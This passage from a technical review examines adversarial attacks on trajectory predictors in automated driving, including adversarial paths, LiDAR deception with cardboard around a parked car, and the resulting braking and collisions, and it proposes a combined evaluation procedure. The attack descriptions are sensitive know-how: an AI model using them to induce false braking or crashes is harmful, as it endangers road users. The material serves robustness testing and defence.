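The predictor receives only an estimate of the path that the attacker drives. A detector estimates the car's position in each sensor reading, and a tracker joins these estimates into a history, usually smoothing out sudden jumps. If a tracker estimates the car's sideways shift by averaging each new measurement with its previous estimate, the zigzag from the white-box example, 2.2 cm to the right and then 2.2 cm to the left, reaches the predictor as 1.1 cm to the right and 0.55 cm to the left. The simple predictor that extends the last movement forecasts a drift of 11 cm instead of 31 cm. For the more gradual path from the same example, the forecast drift drops from 46 cm to 22 cm, so that path keeps a larger share of its effect.

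Random errors of about 10 cm in each measured position would also hide both attacks, because they make the simple predictor's average sideways deviation vary by about 1 m before any smoothing. Real predictors are probably less sensitive, but an attack still has to stand out from ordinary perception errors.

In a whole driving system, a wrong forecast matters only if the planner acts on it. Cao and colleagues therefore also measured AdvDO's effect with each forecast error weighted by how strongly the automated vehicle's planning cost depends on that forecast. When AdvDO fixes the car's starting state, it raises the unweighted ADE of the four models by 70% to 85%, but the weighted ADE by only 40% to 53%, so much of the added error falls on forecasts that hardly affect the plan. AdvDO maximises the unweighted error, and an attack that maximised the weighted error might do more harm.

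An attacker who can only watch the vehicle brake or steer learns little from a failed attempt. The tracker may have smoothed out the adversarial motion, the forecast may have stayed correct, or a wrong forecast may not have changed the planner's output.

### One path for many forecasts

A planner can quickly correct its reaction to a single bad forecast when the next one arrives. Zhang and colleagues therefore also search for one path that maximises the average error over $L_P$ consecutive forecasts:

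$$\max_{\Delta \,\in\, \mathcal{C}} \; \frac{1}{L_P}\sum_{k=1}^{L_P} E_k(H+\Delta),$$

where $E_k$ is the error of forecast $k$. On Apolloscape, six forecasts cover three seconds. The table compares the white-box attack on a single forecast with the attack on all six.

| Measure | One forecast | Six forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in ADE | 239% | 142% |
| Increase in FDE | 206% | 127% |
| Mean sideways deviation | 2.8 m | 0.95 m |
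| Mean deviation along the road | 4.5 m | 1.55 m |

The two deviations for a single forecast are averages of the published results for each model. The paper's text gives 2.49 and 6.31 m instead, but 6.31 m is larger than any average it reports for an individual model.

The deviations fall by about two thirds, while the increase in ADE falls by only about 40%. The simple predictor illustrates a possible reason. Over Apolloscape's six forecast steps, that predictor's average leftward deviation is $4.5\,v - 3.5\,u$, where $v$ is the shift of the last position and $u$ that of the one before. If the attacker can shift each position by up to 1 m and nothing else limits the car's motion, a zigzag between the two extremes makes every forecast wrong by an average of 8 m, alternately to the left and to the right. These errors all add to the ADE, but they cancel when the leftward deviations are averaged.

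An attacker who wants a false lane change needs every forecast to err to the left. The largest possible average error over six forecasts is then 2.2 m. One sudden jump to the left achieves it, with an error of 8 m in the first forecast and 1 m in each of the other five. A steady drift spreads the error more evenly, between 0.5 and 2.2 m per forecast with an average of 1.3 m, but it has to stop after three seconds because the car has then crossed the whole permitted width of 2 m. The average alone doesn't show whether a jump or a drift caused the error, and a planner could react to them very differently. An evaluation should therefore also report the error of each forecast.

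### From a false forecast to a hard brake

An attack of this kind on GRIP++ produces the false lane change that requires emergency braking. The attacker stays within 0.5 m of its original path for three seconds, and the forecast's average leftward deviation reaches 1.27 m, compared with a sideways deviation of 0.18 m before the attack. In the first three forecasts, the attacker's predicted path crosses the automated vehicle's. Zhang and colleagues apply the logic of Apollo's planner, which tries to stop the vehicle before the crossing point, and find that this requires a deceleration of 12 m/s². A real car would usually brake less hard than that, because ordinary tyres can't usually deliver so much deceleration.

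The deviation of 1.27 m is well below their threshold of half a lane width (1.85 m), so a smaller error can evidently be enough to make the planner brake when the two cars are side by side. After GRIP++ was retrained with augmentation and smoothing, the deviation fell by 28%, to 0.91 m, and the required braking fell by half, to 6 m/s². Braking is therefore not proportional to the forecast error, and an evaluator who needs to know the braking has to run the planner.

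In another scene, the attacker drives about 10 m ahead of the automated vehicle and varies its speed slightly. One of the forecasts becomes half as long as it should be, as if the car were about to brake, and the planner slows the vehicle. In the scene where the attack hides a real lane change, the altered path delays the warning by 2.5 seconds. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels 35 m in that time. These scenes all use GRIP++ on Apolloscape and were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed.

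In Zhang and colleagues' simulator test against Apollo 6.0, the predictor forecast a false lane change and the simulated vehicle braked, so the effect can survive in complete driving software. They show one scene and don't report how hard the vehicle braked or how many attempts they made. They also don't say whether they computed the path on Apollo's own predictor, which would make the test a white-box attack, or on another model, which would make it a transfer attack and much stronger evidence of black-box risk.

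### Counting collisions

Cao and colleagues ran two planners on forecasts distorted by the AdvDO attack. The rule-based planner keeps the vehicle in the middle of its lane. The other considers a wider range of paths and uses model predictive control, which chooses controls by simulating their effect over the next few seconds. Without replanning, the vehicle follows a single plan for six seconds. With replanning, it makes a new plan every half second, and the attack has to distort six consecutive forecasts. The table gives the number of scenes out of 150.

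| Outcome | Rule-based planner | Model predictive control |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, without replanning | 26 | 10 |
| Collision, with replanning | 12 | 7 |
| Off road, without replanning | – | 43 |
| Off road, with replanning | – | 23 |

The rule-based planner can't leave the road, but it also can't swerve around an oncoming car. Cao and colleagues think this inability to swerve explains its extra collisions. The other planner leaves the road far more often than it hits anything, so counting only collisions would miss most of its failures.

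Replanning reduces every count. It lets the vehicle correct a bad plan, and it forces the attacker to find a single path that works against six forecasts instead of one, but it's unclear from the counts how much each change contributes. Six seconds without replanning is unrealistic, so the lower counts are the relevant ones for a vehicle on the road. Seven collisions in 150 scenes are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 9%.

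It is also unclear how many of these failures the attack caused, because the results don't include a run without it. The other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the automated vehicle does. If it stops for a car that isn't really turning, the recorded car behind drives into it, as in one scene that Cao and colleagues illustrate. A human driver would often have braked in time. On the other hand, an attack designed to cause collisions could cause more of them than AdvDO, which only maximises the forecast error.

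In a similar test with model predictive control and replanning, Cao and colleagues compared an undefended AgentFormer with one trained using RobustTraj. The attacker could move each position by up to 1 m. The undefended model led to ten collisions and the defended one to none. They don't report how many scenes they ran. Having no collisions would make a true collision rate above 2% unlikely if they ran 150 scenes, but only a rate above about 26% unlikely if they ran ten.

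If they chose the ten scenes because the undefended model had failed there, the comparison also favours any replacement, since a different model would probably avoid some of those collisions by chance. One illustrated scene is a partial check, because an AgentFormer trained with augmentation and smoothing still collides in it. They also don't say whether they computed a new attack for the defended model. If they reused the paths that had fooled the undefended one, the result shows only that those paths don't transfer.

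### Reaching the predictor through LiDAR

An attacker can also leave a car parked and change how the automated vehicle perceives it. Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, place ordinary objects such as pieces of cardboard around a parked car. The vehicle's LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, records the objects together with the car, so the detector gets the car's position and heading wrong. The tracker turns these errors into a false history of movement, and the predictor uses that history to forecast that the parked car will pull out.

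When they placed the cardboard at random, the forecast was wrong but pointed away from the automated vehicle, so it posed no threat. Their attack therefore doesn't maximise the ADE. It tries to bring the false forecast as close as possible to the vehicle's planned path, in two stages:

1. Use projected gradient descent on the predictor to find a harmful error in the parked car's latest position and heading, averaged over several speeds of the approaching vehicle.
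2. Search for object locations that make the detector produce roughly this error.

The attack concentrates on the latest state because the predictors depend on it most. On Trajectron++, altering that state alone reduced the average distance between the forecast and the vehicle's plan from 6.3 to 2.7 m. Altering any one of the three oldest states left the distance at about 6 m.

The attacker needs full knowledge of the detector, tracker and predictor, and has to drive past the parked car beforehand to collect LiDAR data. Lou and colleagues tested the attack on 100 nuScenes scenes by adding simulated objects to the recorded LiDAR data. They report a collision rate of up to 63%, which is the share of forecasts for the parked car that cross the automated vehicle's planned path, not a rate of actual crashes. The planner can still avoid the predicted collision by braking or changing lane.

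In the physical test, researchers put cardboard around a parked car and drove a test vehicle past at 5 or 10 km/h. The attack changed the vehicle's planned path by more than 1 m on average in 18 of 20 runs, while randomly placed cardboard did so in none of ten runs. This control makes the result more convincing than the collision counts for AdvDO. However, the researchers recorded the sensor data during the drive and ran the driving software on it afterwards, so the vehicle didn't react to the false forecast on the road. The speeds were also too low to show much about the danger at normal speeds, since a car braking at 6 m/s² from 10 km/h stops within 65 cm.

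Small changes in the scene weakened the attack. When the researchers moved each piece of cardboard by 30 cm, the attack succeeded in one of five runs. When the vehicle drove 1 m further to one side, the attack succeeded in two or three of five runs, depending on the side.

The attack also loses its effect soon after the vehicle passes the planned point, because the altered state becomes an older part of the history. Yu, Han and colleagues extended the attack to several consecutive forecasts in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (2025). They compute a harmful error in the latest state for each forecast separately, join these errors into a sequence, and use a particle swarm to search for object locations that reproduce it. The search treats each object as a single point, so the result depends less on the object's size and orientation. They evaluate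 the attack on nuScenes and report that it loses less than 25% of its effect under varied conditions.

Computing the errors separately ignores that each altered state stays in the history for the next forecast. On the simple predictor, this method would shift every position in the sequence 1 m to the left. The first forecast would be wrong by 4.5 m, but each later one by only 1 m, because the last two positions would have shifted equally. A search over all the forecasts together would account for this.

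Lou and colleagues also tested several defences against a version of their attack with a 40% collision rate. Adversarial training of the predictor reduced the rate only to 35%. Replacing implausible changes of heading before they reached the predictor reduced it to 25%, and randomly switching off parts of the perception model over five runs reduced it to 18%. Adversarial training was the least effective of these three, at least against an attack that apparently was not designed to overcome any of the defences.

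### What an attacker without the model could achieve

Most of these tests show how a misled predictor can affect a planner, but not how often an attacker without access to the model could mislead the predictor. AdvDO's attacker has full access to the model and advance knowledge of how the traffic will move, so its seven collisions in 150 scenes are a poor estimate of the risk from an attacker on the road who has neither.

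The most useful evidence on attacks without gradients comes from Lou and colleagues' baseline, which tries many object locations, runs the driving software on each and keeps the one that brings the false forecast closest to the vehicle's plan. With 100 queries, their own attack caused a sudden brake, acceleration or lane change in more than half of 400 plans, and the baseline caused 12% fewer. On the test vehicle, the baseline succeeded in six of ten runs, compared with nine of ten for their attack in the same position. But even with 2,000 queries, the baseline's collision rate stayed below their attack's rate with 400. In this setting, knowing the model's gradients mainly reduces the number of queries, although an attacker using the baseline still needs a working copy of the software.

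White-box access also helps less when attacking a complete driving system than when attacking a predictor alone. Lou and colleagues point out that gradients can't pass through the whole chain of modules, so they use gradients only for the predictor and find the object locations by trying different ones. Yu and colleagues use a swarm-based search for the same step. A developer who wants to test the whole system will therefore need a search based on its outputs, even with full access to every part.

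To simulate an attacker with no copy of the predictor, Lou and colleagues computed object locations using Trajectron++ and tested them on a system that used AgentFormer. The collision rate reached 31% with 500 queries. On Trajectron++ itself, the attack reached 40% with 100 queries and 63% with 2,000, so its rate with 500 probably lies between those figures. This suggests the transferred attack was roughly half to three quarters as effective. But the attacker still knew the detector and the tracker, and without a white-box attack on AgentFormer for comparison, it is unclear how much of the drop comes from transfer. Yu and colleagues also say that locations found with white-box access remain effective in a black-box attack.

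Attacks lose strength through transfer, tracking and repeated forecasts, but these losses aren't independent, so multiplying them would give a poor estimate of the black-box risk. A tracker removes sudden zigzags, and an attack that must push many forecasts in the same direction can't rely on them either. Both constraints favour a steady drift, the kind of path that also transferred well between two of the three simple predictors. An attacker who designs a path to survive the whole system may therefore lose less through transfer than the single-forecast tests suggest. Apart from the Apollo case, whose source model is unknown, none of the planner tests with a driven path clearly used a path made on a different predictor, so this remains untested.

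## Combining the tests and reading the result

Gradient attacks, query attacks and transferred paths each give a lower bound on a predictor's worst error, and they can miss different harmful paths. An evaluator should therefore run all of them on the same scenes and keep the worst result for each scene. Zhang and colleagues ran a gradient attack, a swarm attack and a transfer test on the same three predictors, but they averaged each attack's results separately instead of combining them scene by scene.

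### The procedure

1. Write the feasible set as one function that accepts or rejects a finished path, and choose one error measure for every attack to maximise. Draw the scenes at random before running any attack.
2. Measure the predictor's error on the recorded paths and, as a control, on random feasible ones.
3. Try every attack on an undefended predictor. An attack that fails there probably has a bug.
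4. Run the gradient attack on the predictor under test, with any defence included, from at least ten random starts. Add a second version that searches over acceleration and steering.
5. Run a score-based attack, such as the particle swarm, from random starts.
6. Run a decision-based attack with its threshold just above the largest error found so far in each scene.
7. Feed the predictor paths made on other models, including its own undefended version.
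8. Run the query attacks again from the gradient attack's best path, and the gradient attack again from the best path that any other attack found.
9. Check every final path with the function from step 1. If the forecasts are random, score the accepted paths again on new draws. Keep the largest error in each scene.

Carlini and colleagues also advise building a deliberately broken model and confirming that the attacks break it. For a predictor, one could round the input positions to a coarse grid. The gradient attack should then fail, while the swarm attack should still succeed. If both fail, the tests in steps 5 and 6 couldn't have detected unreliable gradients in a real model either.

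DTP-Attack normally looks for the smallest change that pushes the error past a fixed threshold. Step 6 instead sets the threshold just above the worst error found so far. The search can then start from a path outside the limits and move inwards. If it ends within the limits, it has found a path that causes a larger error than any earlier attack did.

The results of steps 5 and 8 need to be recorded separately. A swarm that starts with one particle on the gradient attack's path can't end with a lower error than that path, so it can only improve the bound. But its result no longer shows what an attacker without gradients could find.

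### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented. They give the ADE in metres for a defended predictor in four scenes. Every attack had the same limits.

| Scene | No attack | Gradient | Particle swarm | Transfer | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| C | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| D | 2.7 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
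| Mean | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 5.3 |

A developer who ran only the gradient attack would report that an attacker can raise the error from 2.0 to 2.8 m. That overstates the predictor's robustness, because the gradient attack missed paths within its allowed limits that the other two attacks found in scenes A, B and C. It added 0.8 m of error, at most about a quarter of the 3.3 m or more that was possible.

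The swarm's mean of 4.5 m is too low as well, since the transferred path did more harm in scene C and the gradient attack did more in scene D. Taking the worst error in each scene before averaging gives 5.3 m. For any set of attacks $A$ and scenes $s$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\max_{A} E_A(s)\;\ge\;\max_{A}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}E_A(s),$$

and the two sides are equal only if one attack is at least as good as the others in every scene. The 5.3 m is still a lower bound, and another attack could raise it.

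Croce and Hein found a case like this among image classifiers. One defence had a reported accuracy of 52.4% under attack. Two gradient attacks lowered it to 40.0% and 32.3%, while a third fooled the model on no extra images. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 20.4%. Accuracy was 18.5% when an image counted as lost if any of the four attacks succeeded, so the gradient attacks broke nearly a tenth of the images that had withstood Square Attack.

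### What other patterns would mean

Suppose instead that the same predictor had produced one of these sets of means. The values are again invented and in metres, and the mean with no attack is 2.0 m.

| Pattern | Gradient | Particle swarm | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree, high | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| All agree, low | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Only transfer fails | 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Only the swarm succeeds | 2.3 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
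| Only transfer succeeds | 2.3 | 2.4 | 4.2 |

If all three attacks cause a large error, the predictor is vulnerable whatever the attacker knows, and the gradients are probably sound. If all three cause only a small error, that is the best evidence of robustness that attacks can provide. This evidence is weaker if all three search the same way, so at least one should search over the driver's controls instead of the positions.

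When only the transfer attack fails, anyone with a copy of the predictor can fool it, but the paths built on the test's surrogates did not. This doesn't point to a fault in the gradient test. It gives some reassurance about attackers without a copy, provided that the paths seriously degraded the predictions of the surrogates they were built on. Paths built on a surrogate closer to the target might still succeed, and Carlini and colleagues recommend choosing a surrogate as similar to the defended model as possible.

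If only the swarm succeeds, the gradient search missed harmful paths, and the transfer test did not reveal this failure. The paths are specific to this predictor. The evaluator can rely on this conclusion once step 9 has ruled out scores that arose by chance.

When only transferred paths succeed, the gradient search and the particle swarm search on the target both missed a path that works. This can happen if the output stays flat over most small changes to the path, for example because a filter replaces any slightly unusual history with a standard one. The gradient is then zero, and every particle in the swarm gets the same score. A path made on another model can cross the flat region because its search never depended on the target's output.

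### Sampling error

Li and colleagues report a success rate of 41% for false manoeuvres on Trajectron++ with map, from 100 scenes. If the scenes are independent, the 95% interval for a success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ scenes is approximately

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

which here gives 41% plus or minus 9.6 points, or about 31% to 51%. Halving the interval takes four times as many scenes. Narrowing it to 3 points either way would take about 1,030.

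Many tests have fewer independent scenes than their totals suggest. The 1,024 left turns that Schumann and colleagues attacked came from only 16 drivers, an average of 64 each. If results from the same driver had a correlation of 0.05, the 1,024 turns would carry about as much information as 250 independent ones. Four attacks on the same scene, one for each direction, aren't four independent trials either.

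When two attacks are run on the same scenes, comparing them scene by scene is more precise than comparing two separate intervals. Suppose one attack succeeds in 48 of 100 scenes and another in 41. If the first succeeded everywhere the second did and in seven more scenes, the attacks differed in only those seven, and equally good attacks would produce seven differences that all favor the same attack less than 2% of the time. If the first succeeded alone in 30 scenes and the second alone in 23, equally good attacks would produce a gap of seven or more about 40% of the time. The success rates are the same in both cases, so readers need the results for each scene to tell them apart.

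These calculations account for variation from the choice of scenes but not from the randomness of training. The same predictor, trained again from a different random start, may respond differently to the same attacks, so a claim about the design needs results from several trained copies. One copy is enough if the claim is only about that set of weights.

### Error against the number of queries

Two query attacks can reach the same error after 1,000 forecasts and still support different conclusions. The errors below are invented, in metres.

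| Forecasts per scene | Attack P | Attack Q |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 300 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3,000 | 4.5 | 5.2 |

Attack P has levelled off, so more queries are unlikely to help it. Attack Q is still improving, so its 4.5 m figure depends on when the evaluator stopped. P is the greater danger if an attacker can make only 100 queries, while Q is the better test for a developer who can make thousands. A report that gave only the figures at 1,000 queries would not show these differences.

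When an attack is stopped can determine whether it counts as a success. In the one run that Li and colleagues describe in detail, their measure of the change to the path falls from 9.48 m to 1.20 m after 24 queries and to 0.29 m after 2,007. The first 24 queries account for 90% of the reduction, but if the limit were 1 m on the same measure, an attack stopped there would count as a failure.

The horizontal axis should count every forecast, including those used to find a starting path. For classifiers with random components, Croce and Hein cut Square Attack from 5,000 queries to 1,000 iterations. But each iteration averages 20 runs of the model, so the attack runs the model 20,000 times, four times as often as before.

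### Do rankings hold across attack settings?

Researchers have compared few pairs of models under both white-box and black-box attack. One such pair is Trajectron++ with and without a map. Zhang and colleagues report that the map lowers its ADE under white-box attack by 31%. Li and colleagues find that the map lowers the success rate of DTP-Attack on nuScenes from 78% to 41%. The white-box ranking seems to have carried over to the black-box setting.

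The 31% is probably a slip. In Zhang and colleagues' detailed results, the map lowers the attacked ADE by 22%, from 8.73 to 6.81 m, and the attacked FDE by 31%, from 17.1 to 11.8 m. The map also lowers the ADE without an attack, from 5.31 to 2.69 m, so the attack adds more error with the map (4.12 m) than without it (3.42 m).

The two studies also measure different things. The 41% and 78% are success rates for false manoeuvres, so the closest white-box figures are the signed deviations, in metres:

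| White-box attack on nuScenes | Without map | With map |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| Right | 2.68 | 2.25 |
| Forward | 2.25 | 3.79 |
| Backward | 5.01 | 4.48 |
| Mean | 3.01 | 3.16 |

On these measures the map gives no clear protection, and against false acceleration it makes the predictor worse. The two studies appear to agree only when the ADE in one is compared with a success rate for false manoeuvres in the other.

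The drop from 78% to 41% can't be explained by chance in the choice of scenes, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 24 to 50 points. But even a real agreement between the tests on this one pair of predictors would be weak evidence, because two unrelated tests would rank a pair the same way half the time. They would rank four predictors in the same order only once in 24 times.

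The studies may not be independent either. Both tested randomly chosen scenes, yet their unattacked FDE is the same to three digits in three of the five predictor-dataset combinations they share and differs by at most 4 cm in the other two. Li and colleagues probably reused Zhang and colleagues' trained models and scenes. If so, any peculiarity of those models would appear in both results.

Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, compared four newer predictors, all trained on roundabout data, on recordings from German roundabouts. They computed a set of paths with a gradient attack on each of three models, then ran all four models on every set. The table gives the ADE in metres for the closest of six forecasts, with the deviation limited to 1 m.

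| Predictor | No attack | Paths made on ADAPT | Paths made on AutoBot | Paths made on Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1.74 | 2.32 | 1.79 | 1.83 |
| AutoBot | 1.65 | 14.49 | 14.49 | 14.49 |
| FJMP | 2.02 | 12.52 | 12.57 | 12.66 |
| Wayformer | 1.36 | 10.31 | 10.16 | 10.23 |

Wayformer is the most accurate without an attack, and ADAPT is by far the most accurate under every attack. The four models rank in the same order in all three attack columns, so the white-box and transfer rankings agree here. FJMP has no white-box result because part of its data preparation runs in code that can't compute gradients. An evaluator who ran only white-box attacks would have had to leave FJMP out, even though transferred paths raise its error about sixfold.

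The figures for AutoBot, FJMP and Wayformer are suspiciously uniform, though. An attack should normally do the most harm to the model it was made on, and looser limits should allow more harm. But AutoBot's error is 14.5 m whichever model the attack was made on, and stays the same when the limit is 0.25 m instead of 1 m. A likely explanation is that something common to all the altered paths causes most of the error. The attack smooths each path to keep it drivable, and Schumann and colleagues suggest that this is why ADAPT does slightly better on some attacked paths than on the originals. The same smoothing could be raising the other three models' errors.

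Running the attack code on the recorded paths with the perturbation set to zero would settle this. If AutoBot's error were still about 14 m, the result would be weak evidence about transfer. Schumann and colleagues conclude from the uniform errors that an attacker may not need access to the particular model in a vehicle, but that conclusion is premature without this control.

The order also depends on the training data. Among models trained on Argoverse 2, a large, mostly US dataset, FJMP has a smaller error under attack than Wayformer, about 6.5 m against 8.3 m. In a separate test without attacks, Schumann and colleagues trained each predictor nine times on different parts of that dataset. When scored on all road users jointly, FJMP did better than Wayformer on some splits and worse on others. A ranking based on one trained copy of each predictor can therefore change when the predictors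 are retrained.

### What another team needs to check the result

After examining nine defences in 2018, Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them, according to Carlini and colleagues, who therefore ask developers to release their code and the exact model they tested. For a trajectory predictor, another team needs at least:

- the trained weights, the data preparation code, and the rule for choosing or scoring paths when the model returns several;
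- the identity of every scene, how the evaluator chose them, and what happened to scenes where the error was already above the success threshold;
- the feasible set as code, including how it calculates acceleration from positions and whether it restricts the car's future path;
- the formula and unit of each error measure and of the change to the path;
- for each attack, the access it used, its settings, its random starts, and its total number of forecasts and gradients;
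- the error in every scene without an attack, under random changes and under each attack;
- the altered paths themselves.

The paths are the most useful item and the one papers most often leave out. Anyone with the model can run it on the published paths and confirm the reported errors with one forecast per scene, or a few if the forecasts are random, while rerunning the searches would take thousands of forecasts. A second team that prefers stricter limits can discard the paths that break them and see how much of the error remains.

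It also helps to report how hard the altered paths are to drive. For each attack in the left-turn test, Schumann and colleagues give the maximum and average displacement and the average acceleration and curvature. The attack that raised the ADE to 4.05 m had an average curvature corresponding to a turning radius of about 5 cm, which is too tight for a car to drive.

### Benchmarks and shared code

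STEP is the closest thing to a common benchmark for this work. It runs nine trajectory predictors on 12 datasets under the same conditions and includes two attack methods, one that alters positions and one that alters the driver's controls. Schumann and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that no other framework offered such attacks ready to use. The paper describes no decision-based attack and no combined score for each scene, but users can add their own attacks. The experiment on the four predictors shows that the framework can test attack paths generated on one model against another.

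Zhang and colleagues have published their code, as have Li and colleagues. Together with STEP, these projects cover gradient, score-based, decision-based and transfer attacks. They use different limits on the path and support different predictors, so anyone combining them would still have to connect the attacks to one feasible set and one scoring function.

Image classification has had a shared benchmark for years. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than 120 defended models at the time. For each model, it lists both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated.

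A leaderboard for predictors could use the same two columns, listing the error under a fixed set of attacks beside the largest known error. The second column would be easy to maintain. Contributors would submit a path for a scene, and the benchmark would check it against the feasible set, run the predictor and keep the path if it caused a larger error than the current record. The path could come from gradients, a swarm search or another model.
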